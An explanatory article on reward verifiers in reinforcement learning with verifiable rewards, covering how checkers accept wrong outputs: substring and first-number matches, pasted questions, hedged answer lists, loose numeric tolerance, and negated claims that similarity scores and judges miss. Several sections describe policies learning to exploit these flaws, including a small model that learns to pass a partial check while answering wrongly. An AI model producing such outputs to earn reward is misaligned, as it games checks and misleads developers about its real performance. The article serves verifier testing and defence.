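# Testing reward verifiers for exploitable errors: pasted prompts, repeated keywords, negated claims and other wrong outputs that get rewarded

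## How a verifier assigns reward, and what counts as fooling it

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models using rewards from an automatic check of each output. Developers use it late in training, mainly to improve a model's mathematics and programming. The check replaces the human ratings that earlier methods relied on. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) gave the method its name. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now depend on RLVR because the reward takes little computation, needs no human annotation and has a reputation for being hard to game.

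That reputation depends on the verifier, the program or model that turns an output into a reward. Some verifiers reject a correct answer over a stray full stop, and others accept wrong answers or outputs that contain no answer. Wrongly accepting an output does more harm in training than in a one-off test, because the policy (the language model being trained) becomes more likely to write whatever earned the reward.

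### The training loop

Suppose a prompt asks a model to calculate 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on thousands of sums like this one. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several outputs for the same prompt, which differ because it samples each token from a probability distribution. The verifier compares each output with the reference answer, here 79.637, and returns 1 if it accepts the output and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the rewarded outputs more probable, and the process repeats with new prompts.

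Lambert and colleagues, who named the method, ran this loop on roughly 30,000 prompts, with a reward of 10 instead of 1. For GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems, their verifier compared the final number in the output with the stored label. Their objective also subtracted a penalty that grew as the policy moved away from the starting model. When they weakened the penalty, which gave the reward more weight, the policy moved further and its average score across benchmarks typically fell.

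The policy doesn't need to see the verifier's code. Ray (2026) points out in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* that repeated reward feedback is enough: the policy samples outputs, the verifier scores them, and the policy then produces similar outputs more or less often depending on their scores.

### Kinds of verifier, and where each can err

An answer checker is a rule-based verifier. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes how it extracts part of the output, normalises it, compares it with the reference answer and gives a verdict. Each of these steps can go wrong.

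Extraction means finding the answer in the text. One of Ray's deliberately faulty checkers takes the first number in the output as the answer. For the sum above, it would reward an output that opens with 79.637 and concludes with −33.054.

Normalisation removes differences that should not matter, such as spaces or typesetting commands. If it removes too little, the checker rejects correct answers. Xin found that, by default, the open-source library math-verify accepted some expressions but rejected the same expressions followed by a full stop. Removing too much makes different answers identical, as when a rule that deletes minus signs along with other punctuation makes −5 equal to 5.

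The comparison may be too strict or too loose. Exact string matching treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. A numeric tolerance accepts both, but it also accepts wrong answers that are close enough to the right one.

The checker's last step is to return a verdict, but sometimes it returns none because it crashes on the input or runs out of time. The training system usually gives such an output no reward. Xin argues for counting these cases separately from real rejections, since a checker that crashes on every wrong answer would otherwise appear to have rejected them all. For example, Ray found that the validator jsonschema accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls (structured requests to other software), but it had parsed none of them, so the result doesn't show whether it can detect a faulty call.

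A judge is a language model used as a verifier. Where a reference answer exists, the judge receives the question, the reference answer and the output, and decides whether the output's answer matches the reference. It can recognise "one half" as 0.5 without a specific rule. However, extraction, normalisation and comparison all happen inside one model, so nobody can inspect them separately. Because the output is part of the judge's input, wording unrelated to the answer may also shift the verdict; Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. A generative judge writes text, often with reasoning, before its verdict, while a discriminative judge is trained to output only the verdict.

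For tasks without a single right answer, such as open-ended writing or medical advice, developers give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. The judge checks each criterion, and the reward combines the results. The judge can wrongly decide that a response meets a criterion. It can also apply every criterion correctly and still reward a bad response because the rubric left out something important. Gupta and Joshi stress that a better judge fixes only the first problem.

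On one reading of the literature, rules that match answers mostly err by rejecting correct outputs, and generative judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones, though both have exceptions. Test suites, which verify code by running it, tend to accept wrong programs whose bugs the tests miss. A wrong output can also be rewarded without any error in these steps. The stored reference answer may be wrong, so that a correct comparison rewards a wrong answer. Or the policy may have access to the verifier's files and alter them, which is a failure of computer security more than of checking.

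### False positives and false negatives

Ray defines the dangerous event with two functions of an output c. A(c) is 1 if the verifier accepts the output and 0 if it does not. T(c) is 1 if the output is in truth correct and 0 if it is wrong. A false positive is an output for which

A(c) = 1 and T(c) = 0.

Here, an output "fools" a verifier when A(c) = 1 and T(c) = 0. The term doesn't imply intention, and the output may be a clever imitation of an answer or an empty string. A false negative is the reverse, A(c) = 0 and T(c) = 1. Ray ran 100 prepared outputs to simple arithmetic tasks through math-verify and got the following counts.

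| | Accepted | Not accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 10 (false positives) | 50 | 60 |
| Correct outputs | 40 | 0 (false negatives) | 40 |

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, here 10/60, or 16.7%. The false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it does not accept, here 0/40.

A false positive rate depends on the set of test outputs as well as the verifier. All ten of Ray's false positives were "partial answers", which mention the right value in running prose without marking it as the final answer, and math-verify accepted every partial answer in the set. If thirty of the sixty wrong outputs had been partial answers, the rate would presumably have been at least 50% with the same library. The rate also depends on what counts as correct for the task. Ray requires a marked final answer, but a designer who accepts the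 right value anywhere in the text could count the same ten outputs as correct and report no false positives. Gupta and Joshi raise the same issue about reasoning. If the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is also a false positive.

Someone therefore has to know T(c), and the training run cannot supply it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for a verifier that accepts every correct output. RLVR then maximises the probability of a correct output plus the probability of an accepted error, and an equal gain in either raises the expected reward equally. The proof compares a world in which every accepted output is correct with one in which some are wrong, where the verifier returns the same verdicts in both. The prompts, outputs, rewards and gradients follow the same distribution in both worlds, so no monitor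 that reads only those can tell them apart. A person can do so by redoing the calculation, but this adds information from outside the training record.

Testers avoid the problem by building probes, which are outputs made to test whether a verifier errs. They know in advance whether each probe is correct. Xin changes the meaning of a reference answer, for instance by adding 1 to it, so any acceptance is a false positive and nobody has to check it.

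### What one accepted error does to an update

Many RLVR systems turn rewards into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO samples a group of outputs for one prompt (64 in their own run) and scores each against the rest of its group. The score is the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

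Every token (a word or fragment of a word) in an output receives that output's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. The probability changes more when the advantage is further from zero, within limits that keep any single update small.

Now suppose all eight outputs to a difficult prompt are wrong, but the verifier accepts one. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, so the mean is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.331. After normalization, the accepted output gets (1 − 0.125)/0.331, about +2.65, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331, about −0.38. The update pushes the policy towards the accepted error and away from seven outputs that were no worse.

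If the verifier had rejected all eight, every reward would have equalled the mean and the group would have produced no update. So on a prompt the policy cannot yet solve, a single false positive supplies the entire signal.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives the general formula for rewards of 0 and 1. If the verifier accepts a share p of the outputs, an accepted output gets √((1 − p)/p) and a rejected one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). For a group of eight:

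| Outputs accepted | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no update | no update |

Accepted outputs are reinforced most strongly when they are rare. In a group of 64, a single accepted output would get +7.94. If two outputs in a group of eight are accepted, one correct and one wrong, both get +1.73. If seven of the eight contain an error that the verifier accepts, the one without it gets −2.65, though it might be a correct answer in a format that the verifier rejects.

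These numbers are so large because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this division favours questions on which the outputs vary little in correctness. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits it, so the eight outputs in the example get +0.875 or −0.125, which moves the model in the same direction but less strongly. Mroueh also proves that, under idealised conditions, GRPO raises the probability of a reward of 1 above that of the starting model. Gupta and Joshi infer from this that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

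### Random and systematic errors

The policy learns an error only if the same feature earns the reward repeatedly. One lucky acceptance isn't enough, because the push of +2.65 applies to every token of the accepted output, most of which had nothing to do with the acceptance, and the next group may push the other way.

Egashira and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct. It is systematic if its probability also depends on other features of the prompt and output, such as whether the output contains a certain word. A trigger is a feature that makes a verifier accept a wrong output.

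Suppose two verifiers accept every correct output and start with the same false-positive rate, 20%. The first accepts any wrong output with probability 0.2. The second accepts a wrong output exactly when it contains the word "Certainly", which 20% of wrong outputs do at the start of training. Under the first verifier, a wrong output earns 0.2 on average however it is worded and a correct one earns 1, so the policy can raise its average reward only by being right more often. Under the second, a wrong output with the word earns 1, as much as a correct answer, and a wrong output without it earns 0. The policy can then also raise its reward by adding the word, which on a hard sum is far easier than getting the sum right. As the word spreads, the second verifier's false-positive rate climbs towards 100%, while the first's stays at 20%. Ray's faulty checkers behaved like the second verifier, in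 that each bug let through a recognisable family of wrong outputs.

Much of the theory of imperfect verifiers concerns the random kind. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model the verifier as a noisy channel with one false-positive rate and one false-negative rate. The gap in expected reward between a correct and a wrong output is then

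J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate,

which is 0.8 for the random verifier above. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, predict that as long as J is above zero, noise changes how fast the policy learns and not where it ends up. At J = 0 training brings no systematic improvement, and below zero accuracy falls. Gupta and Joshi add that with a fixed training budget, or with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, random errors can lower the final accuracy as well. Cai and colleagues derive corrections to the update from the error rates, but Gupta and Joshi found no test of these corrections against errors that a policy can learn to trigger.

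Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable only if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Such errors lead to reward hacking, in which training raises the measured reward while the quality it was meant to measure stays the same or falls. A false positive can be systematic without being useful to a policy. One checker in Xin's audit accepted numbers within 0.01% of the reference answer, so it rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upwards, a pattern hidden by the overall rate of 16%. A policy gains from this error only when its answer is already very close to the right number, and it cannot control which prompts have large answers, whereas it can use an opening word on every prompt.

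## Wrong answers that contain the right string

The simplest answer checkers search the output for the reference answer. They take a few lines of code and are often right when the output is a plain attempt at the question. However, they wrongly accept outputs that contain the reference string but give a different answer, several answers or none.

Take the question "Which is larger, 9 or 12?", with 12 as the reference answer. A developer could check outputs with any of these rules:

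- Substring: accept if the characters "12" appear anywhere.
- First number: accept if the first number in the output is 12.
- Last number: accept if the last number in the output is 12.
- Whole-number match: accept if 12 appears anywhere as a complete number.
- Marked final answer: accept if the text after "Final answer:" is exactly "12".

Developers use the loose rules in practice. *R1-Searcher* (2025) compares substring matching, which it calls "cover exact match", with other rewards for training a model to use a search engine. Some evaluation tools fall back on the last number when they find no marker. The table shows how each rule grades seven outputs, with wrong grades in bold.

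| Output | Correct? | Substring | First number | Last number | Whole number | Marked final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | no | **accept** | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| It is not 12 but 9 | no | **accept** | **accept** | reject | **accept** | reject |
| Which is larger, 9 or 12? | no | **accept** | reject | **accept** | **accept** | reject |
| 12 or 9 | no | **accept** | **accept** | reject | **accept** | reject |
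| 12 | yes | accept | accept | accept | accept | **reject** |
| twelve | yes | **reject** | **reject** | **reject** | **reject** | **reject** |
| Final answer: 12 | yes | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept |

The substring rule accepts all four wrong outputs. It accepts 112 because it compares characters rather than numbers. The whole-number match rejects 112 because another digit touches the 12. But the usual way of writing this rule, a search for 12 between two word boundaries, still wrongly accepts −12 and 0.12.

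Both rules ignore the words around the number, so they accept "It is not 12 but 9". Similarity scores and some judges also mishandle negation. Both rules also accept a pasted copy of the question, because it lists 12 as an option. Pasting "What is 7 + 5?" would get no reward, because that question doesn't contain the answer.

The first-number and last-number rules make fewer errors here, but that depends on the wording of the probes. The first-number rule wrongly accepts "It is not 12 but 9", and the last-number rule would wrongly accept "9, not 12". Pasting the question passes the last-number rule, but it would have passed the first-number rule instead if the question had listed 12 before 9. The last-number rule also rejects the correct sentence "12 is larger than 9" and accepts the false sentence "9 is larger than 12".

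Only the marked final answer rule rejects all four wrong outputs, but it also rejects a correct "12" without the marker. This may matter little in training, because the prompt can ask for the marker and the policy can learn to write it. Gupta and Joshi cite policies that learned to append a box to their answers to satisfy math-verify. No rule in the table accepts "twelve", and adding the marker wouldn't help, because the comparison is exact. "Final answer: 12.0" fails for the same reason.

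A policy could exploit the substring and whole-number rules while ignoring the question. An output that lists every whole number from 0 to 999 would earn the reward on any question whose answer lies in that range. Something similar happened in preliminary experiments for *ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains models to search using a simulated search engine. With a reward called exact match, the policy tended to write excessively long answers, which raised the chance of including the correct one. Comparing the whole answer with the reference would have earned these outputs no reward, so the check presumably looked for the reference inside the answer.

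ZeroSearch replaced this reward with an F1 score, which is twice the number of words that the output and the reference share, divided by the total number of words in both. "12" then earns 1, "12 or 9" earns 2 × 1/(3 + 1) = 0.5, and longer lists earn less. But "Final answer: 12" also has three words, so it too earns 0.5 if the score covers the whole output. The checker therefore still has to separate the answer from the surrounding words before scoring it. A length penalty doesn't fully remove the incentive to hedge either. In *MaskSearch* (2025), a policy under such a penalty still gained by listing candidate answers.

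### Finding the answer in longer outputs

Real outputs contain a page of working, and most of the numbers in it are not the answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how much the extraction rule matters by scoring one saved set of outputs three times. The outputs were the model Qwen3-8B's responses to the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K.

| Extraction rule | Outputs scored correct | Accuracy |
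|---|---|---|
| Last number in the output | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after a marker of four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equation, then the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The phrase rule did badly because in some outputs it picked up an intermediate step of the calculation. If used as a reward, it would have given zero to at least 472 outputs that the last-number rule accepts.

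The rule that gives the highest score isn't necessarily the best one. Verma found that the last-number rule recovered answers from outputs that continued past the marker or gave a later final value. But without independent labels, some of the additional acceptances could be false positives, and Verma doesn't claim that any of the three rules is correct in general.

Many tools try several patterns in order of reliability. The set-up in *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026), based on math-verify, first tries an explicit "Final answer is 3. I hope", then other final-answer phrases and boxed expressions, then "answer: 3", then "answer is 3", and finally any number. This last step can pick up a number that the model never gave as its answer, but a manual inspection of every item found no such error.

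That result is reassuring for a benchmark, where the models had no incentive to reach the fallback. In training, a policy can earn more reward by leaving out the markers to reach the fallback, if the fallback is more lenient than the patterns above it. A similar fallback probably also explains why math-verify accepted all ten of Ray's partial answers, in which the right value appeared in prose.

Markers can also lead a checker to the wrong answer. HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, the documentation of another extraction tool, includes a solution that uses boxes as mathematical notation. The solution boxes 11, 20 and finally 12, then concludes in words that the answer is 6. The tool returns 6. A checker that takes the last boxed expression, the convention in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), would return 12. If the correct answer were 12, it would reward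 this output even though the solution concludes that the answer is 6.

A checker needs a rule for outputs with two final answers, such as "Final answer: 9. Final answer: 12." If it accepts the output when either answer matches, it rewards hedging just as it would by accepting "12 or 9", and the policy can mark any number of answers. Grading only the last marked answer removes most of the benefit of listing and gives credit to a model that corrects itself. Rejecting every output with conflicting answers is stricter, but then a genuine correction gets no reward. The right rule depends on what the prompt asked for, so the prompt should state which one applies.

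### Ray's loose and strict checkers

Ray measured how many wrong answers these errors let through by running two checkers on the same outputs. The loose checker takes the first number it finds, requires no answer marker, ignores conflicting final answers and accepts nearby values. The strict checker requires "Final answer:" or a box, rejects conflicting answers and allows only a small numerical difference. The outputs came from templates applied to simple arithmetic tasks. Some contradicted themselves or mentioned the right value only in passing, and others wrote the number as a word, a percentage or an equivalent fraction.

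Each of ten random seeds drew 120 wrong and 80 correct outputs from a larger pool. On average, the loose checker accepted 83.2% of the wrong outputs (95% confidence interval 82.4% to 84.1%), and the strict checker accepted none. The interval is narrow because the seeds all drew from the same pool. It measures variation within that pool and gives little information about the outputs that a trained model would write.

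A checker can reach a false-positive rate of zero by rejecting everything, but Ray's other figures make it unlikely that the strict checker did so. The loose checker accepted and the strict checker rejected 49.8% of all outputs, or about 100 of the 200. The loose checker's false positives account for about 100 outputs, so the strict checker must have rejected few, if any, of the correct outputs that the loose one accepted.

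Ray then added the strict rules one at a time.

| Checker | Wrong outputs accepted, of 120 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 100 | .833 |
| Also requires a marked final answer | 28 | .233 |
| Also rejects contradictions | 28 | .233 |
| Also compares numbers tightly | 0 | 0 |

Requiring the marker removed 72 of the 100 false positives. The contradiction check, which Ray added later, appears to remove none, but the marker requirement may already have removed the contradictory outputs. Testing each rule alone would show whether the contradiction check removes any false positives by itself.

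The same method gave similar results for other kinds of output. For JSON tool calls, the loose verifier accepted 86.9% of the wrong outputs, and checking argument values removed more errors than any other step. For short programs, it accepted 55.7% of the wrong outputs, partly because it counted printed text as a correct result. Requiring the function to return the right value cut the rate to 26%, and hidden tests cut it to zero. In a separate set of 20 programs modelled on a standard coding benchmark, the loose verifier accepted all 16 wrong programs and the strict one accepted none.

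Ray also replayed the arithmetic outputs through a checker that uses the algebra library SymPy and accepts only marked final answers. Of the 100 outputs, 40 were correct, and both this checker and math-verify accepted all of them. Math-verify also accepted ten partial answers, which the SymPy checker rejected. Ray presents the difference between 40 and 50 accepted outputs as a trade-off, but it consists entirely of these false positives. The SymPy checker failed to parse 24 outputs, against ten for math-verify. All 24 were wrong, so the narrower format did not cause it to reject any correct answers in this set, though it might if correct answers were more varied.

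On arithmetic, a search that saw only the loose checker's rewards found an accepted error within two queries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four queries in all 100. It found none with the strict checker. These numbers partly reflect how many errors the pool contained. If three quarters of the templates fooled the checker, two random draws would include at least one such template about 94% of the time.

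Training then favored wrong outputs that the loose checker rewarded. Ray used a very small learner that keeps one adjustable weight per template and raises the weights of templates that earn reward. Trained on the loose checker, it reached an average reward of 0.972, but the strict checker accepted only 16.9% of its outputs. Trained on the strict checker, its average reward and measured correctness were both 0.906. A second method, which kept and modified the highest-scoring templates, produced the same pattern, with a reward of 0.967 and correctness of 0.154 under the loose checker.

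The study shows that these bugs are easy to find and that reward feedback favours outputs that exploit them, but not how common the bugs are in practice. Ray put them into the loose checkers deliberately, the tasks were synthetic, and no experiment trained a neural network. A template learner can choose an output that the checker wrongly accepts only because someone has already written it, whereas a language model would have to produce that output itself before training could reinforce it.

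Ray's labels also count an answer as correct only if it is marked, so some of the 72 outputs the marker requirement removed may have stated the right value in a form another developer would accept. Because the strict checker applies the same requirement, its agreement with the labels is unsurprising.

Checkers in use do much better on ordinary outputs. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on 750 model answers to hard-to-verify problems. None accepted more than 1.6% of the wrong answers, though the most cautious recognised only 10.1% of the correct ones. The 1.6% maximum is compatible with Ray's 83.2% because nobody wrote the 750 answers to fool a checker, and Ray's loose checker was deliberately faulty.

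Moya and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, so it would accept 112 when the answer is 12. Each prompt also contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so copying the hint earned the reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

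So a real language model can learn to pass a partial-match check almost every time while getting nearly every answer wrong. This experiment doesn't show whether it would find the trick unaided, because the hint contained a usable wrong answer and the researchers had already fine-tuned the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were wrong answers that the check accepted, before reinforcement learning began.

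### Numbers that are nearly right

Ray's last 28 false positives disappeared only when the numeric comparison became tighter. The comparison needs some tolerance because decimals often need rounding and software represents many of them inexactly. But a tolerance that suits numbers of one size may be very unsuitable for numbers of another.

This is what went wrong in the checker from Xin's audit that accepts off-by-one answers once the reference reaches 10,000. It compares strings, then numbers, then symbolic expressions, and its numeric step accepts an answer a for a reference r when

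|a − r| ≤ 0.0001 × |r|.

The checker lets an answer differ by at most 0.0012 from a reference of 12, but by up to 100 from a reference of 1,000,000. Of the 1,287 off-by-one probes it judged, it accepted all 206 with a reference of 10,000 or more and no others. The other three checkers in the audit accepted none of those 206.

A fixed tolerance has the opposite weakness. If a checker allows any difference up to 0.01, it accepts 0.012 for a reference of 0.003, which is four times the reference. The simple fix is to require an exact match for whole-number answers and keep the tolerance for measurements and rounded decimals. This requires knowing which kind of answer each question expects, and the stored reference doesn't always show that. For example, a reference of 10,000 could be an exact count or a rounded estimate.

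Numerical tolerance can still cause errors after developers have fixed cruder problems. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports a blinded human audit of 100 valid and 100 invalid outputs, in which the verifier wrongly accepted two and wrongly rejected two. These errors concerned numerical tolerance and whether two geometric results were equivalent. Accepting two of 100 invalid outputs is a low error rate, but an estimate based on so few errors is rough, and a policy could still exploit wrong answers that fall within the tolerance.

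### Correct answers that strict comparison rejects

Exact comparison avoids all these false positives but rejects many correct answers. On 500 mathematics problems, Cai and colleagues found that a rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. In one case, the reference was 448/15625 and the checker rejected the model's answer of 0.028672, which is exactly equal, because it required a fraction. *TinyV* (2025) lists rejections over even smaller differences, such as "f(x)=2x" instead of "f(x) = 2 x", or an interval ending in ∞ instead of +∞.

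Xin measured this kind of error on a larger scale by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, so any rejection of a rewrite is a false negative. The audit covered four checkers. Two of them are the same library, math-verify, with different settings: one extracts LaTeX expressions and the other extracts plain expressions.

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Inputs that received a verdict | Accepted, without synthetic reference answers |
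|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | 100% | 87.8% |
| String, numeric and symbolic cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| math-verify, LaTeX (default) | 79.9% | 100% | 84.1% |
| math-verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 57.5% |

The range from 53.8% to 95.2% slightly overstates the differences between the four checkers. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle, so they were not all tested on exactly the same set. About 2,000 of the reference answers were also synthetic, written to cover rare forms such as sets and intervals. Without them, the range narrows to 57.5% to 88.3%, so the choice of checker still affects which correct answers are rewarded.

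Naming the library is not enough to identify the verifier, because the two settings of math-verify gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the default setting's failures. Removing a trailing full stop or line break before the comparison is an easy fix, and it doesn't make the verifier accept wrong numbers.

The cascade accepted every equivalent rewrite on which it returned a verdict, and the 12.7% it didn't accept were all inputs it couldn't process. A developer who tested it only on correct answers would therefore have found no wrong verdicts, even though it also accepts 10,001 for 10,000. The string normaliser accepted the largest share of rewrites and none of the off-by-one answers, so a checker can tolerate different formats without tolerating wrong values.

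Components can also have conflicting format requirements. The string normaliser accepted none of the boxed answers in the audit, because it compares answers without extracting them. The default setting of math-verify accepted 75.1% of them, and the plain-expression setting 8.0%. With the prefix "The answer is", acceptance ranged from 28.2% to 48.9% across these three. Xin treats these as differences in expected input, not defects. They would still matter in training, because correct outputs would get no reward if the prompt asked for a boxed answer and the normaliser couldn't read it.

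Developers often respond to false negatives by checking rejected outputs a second time. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a manual comparison of maths verifiers, two of which had higher rates of both false positives and false negatives. The resulting procedure parses the answer with math-verify and accepts it if the parsed text matches the reference. Otherwise it runs math-verify's fuller comparison. The second comparison can recover a correct answer that the first missed, but it can't reverse an acceptance, so the procedure accepts every wrong output that either step would accept alone.

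In the "9 or 12" example, if a developer keeps the check on the marked final answer and adds the whole-number match as a fallback, the bare "12" passes, but so do "It is not 12 but 9", the pasted question and "12 or 9". The combined checker gives the same verdicts as the whole-number match alone, so the strict rule has no effect. Converting number words to digits after extraction works better, because the checker can then accept "Final answer: twelve" and still reject all four wrong outputs.

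## Negated and contradictory claims

Many differently worded sentences can correctly answer a question such as "What does this drug do?", so developers score an output's similarity to a reference sentence or ask a judge to compare the two. Both methods can reward an output that means the opposite of the reference, because a claim and its denial share a topic and most of their words.

The output "the drug does not lower blood pressure" contradicts the reference "the drug lowers blood pressure" but shares the words "the", "drug", "blood" and "pressure" with it. The reference has five words and the output has seven, so the F1 score that ZeroSearch used is 2 × 4/(5 + 7) = 0.67. Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words found in both sentences divided by the number found in either, is 4/8 = 0.50.

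| Output | Correct? | F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| the drug lowers blood pressure | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| the drug never lowers blood pressure | no | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| the drug raises blood pressure | no | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| the drug does not lower blood pressure | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| blood pressure falls with this medicine | yes | 0.36 | 0.22 |

The correct paraphrase gets the lowest score, so no threshold can accept it and reject the three false sentences. A negation also lowers the score less as answers get longer. An output that copies a 50-word reference and adds one "not" has an F1 of 100/101, or 0.99.

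Researchers train models on such scores. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) tried a reward that multiplied the Jaccard similarity between a model's reasoning and a reference text by a penalty for repetition. The reward encouraged the model to mention the right clinical terms but did not depend on the logic connecting them. It worked less well than a reward based on paths through a knowledge graph.

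### Scores based on embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, and equals 1 when they are identical. It gives credit to paraphrases that word overlap would miss. However, sentences on the same topic tend to get similar vectors, even when one denies what the other claims. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) found that most general-purpose embedding models failed even a simple example of negation.

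*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) uses cosine similarity s as its main training reward. The reward is zero if s is at or below a threshold τ, and (s − τ)/(1 − τ) above it. If τ were 0.6 and a negated sentence had a similarity of 0.9, the false output would get a reward of 0.75. Such rewards are attractive because they give nearly every output a graded score. In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025), training on embedding similarity made steady progress, while a binary correctness reward mostly stayed near zero. According to the same paper, generic outputs can exploit the similarity reward, which also inherits the embedding model's blind spots.

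BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compares individual tokens instead of whole sentences. It matches each token in the output with the most similar token in the reference and averages the similarities. It then does the same for each reference token and combines the two averages into an F1 score. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses BERTScore as a training reward.

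An example with invented similarities shows why "not" has little effect on the score. Suppose five words of the negated drug sentence match the reference at 0.95, while "does" and "not" match at only 0.60. The average over the output's words is (5 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.60)/7 = 0.85. Every word of the reference still has a good match, so the average over the reference's words is 0.95, and the combined score is 0.90.

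### Measured drops in similarity scores

Most direct tests of negation predate 2025. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) gives an example of a sentence that both paraphrases and negates the reference. BLEURT-20, a model trained to predict text quality on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, scored the sentence 0.67.

They also measured how strongly several scores reacted to specific translation errors. A higher number in the table means a stronger reaction. NegMPNet is the embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2 after further training on negated sentences and paraphrases.

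| Change to the translation | BLEURT-20 | all-mpnet-base-v2 | NegMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by an unrelated translation | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Antonym | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Name replaced | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Number replaced | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

BLEURT-20 reacted to a negation about as weakly as to a missing noun (0.14). Further training made the embedding model much more sensitive to negation but less sensitive to a replaced name. It also lowered the model's average on a general embedding benchmark from 58.78 to 57.16 and its document retrieval score from 43.10 to 36.12. A developer who makes a similarity score more sensitive to negation should therefore retest it on other errors.

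In *DEMETR* (2022), the benchmark that supplied the translations, BERTScore ranked the original translation above its negated version in 99.6% of cases. COMET, another trained metric, did so in 99.4%, and COMET-QE, a version that works without a reference, in 83.7%. These results are compatible with the small score changes described above, because a score can fall almost every time and still fall only slightly.

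A small drop in score for negated outputs can be enough for training if the outputs differ in nothing else. Suppose a GRPO group contains four correct outputs scored 0.95 and four negated ones scored 0.90. The mean is 0.925 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as with rewards of 1 and 0. But real outputs also differ in wording. A correct paraphrase scored 0.80 would rank below the negated outputs, and a threshold of 0.85 would accept all eight original outputs but reject the paraphrase.

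Automatic graders of students' typed short answers probably have the same weakness when they rely on embeddings, but measurements of their negation errors are hard to find. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) studied graders in medical education, focusing on the strategies students use when unsure of an answer, and proposed adversarial training as a defence.

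### Do judges handle negation better?

*Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) notes that embedding scores would probably rate "Jan goes to work" and "Jan does not go to work" as very similar. Partly for this reason, it uses a judge, which can in principle compare the claims themselves.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reviews a 2023 study in which GPT-3 and similar models were often insensitive to negation, and larger models did worse unless they had been instruction-tuned. Open-source models had the same problem in a 2026 audit the paper also describes, endorsing prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation. Those models were answering ethical questions, though, and grading a claim against a reference may be easier.

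The main early result for judges comes from FBI, a 2024 benchmark of 2,400 deliberately damaged answers. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges missed the drop in quality in more than half of FBI's cases on average, and did better with a reference answer. The paper's own experiments, from 2025, replaced facts in correct answers step by step to produce four increasingly wrong versions. RAGAS factual correctness, a metric that splits an answer into separate claims and checks each against the reference, tracked the decline better than judges that scored the whole answer. Checking claims separately should also help with negation, because a negated claim then counts as a full error even if only one word has changed.

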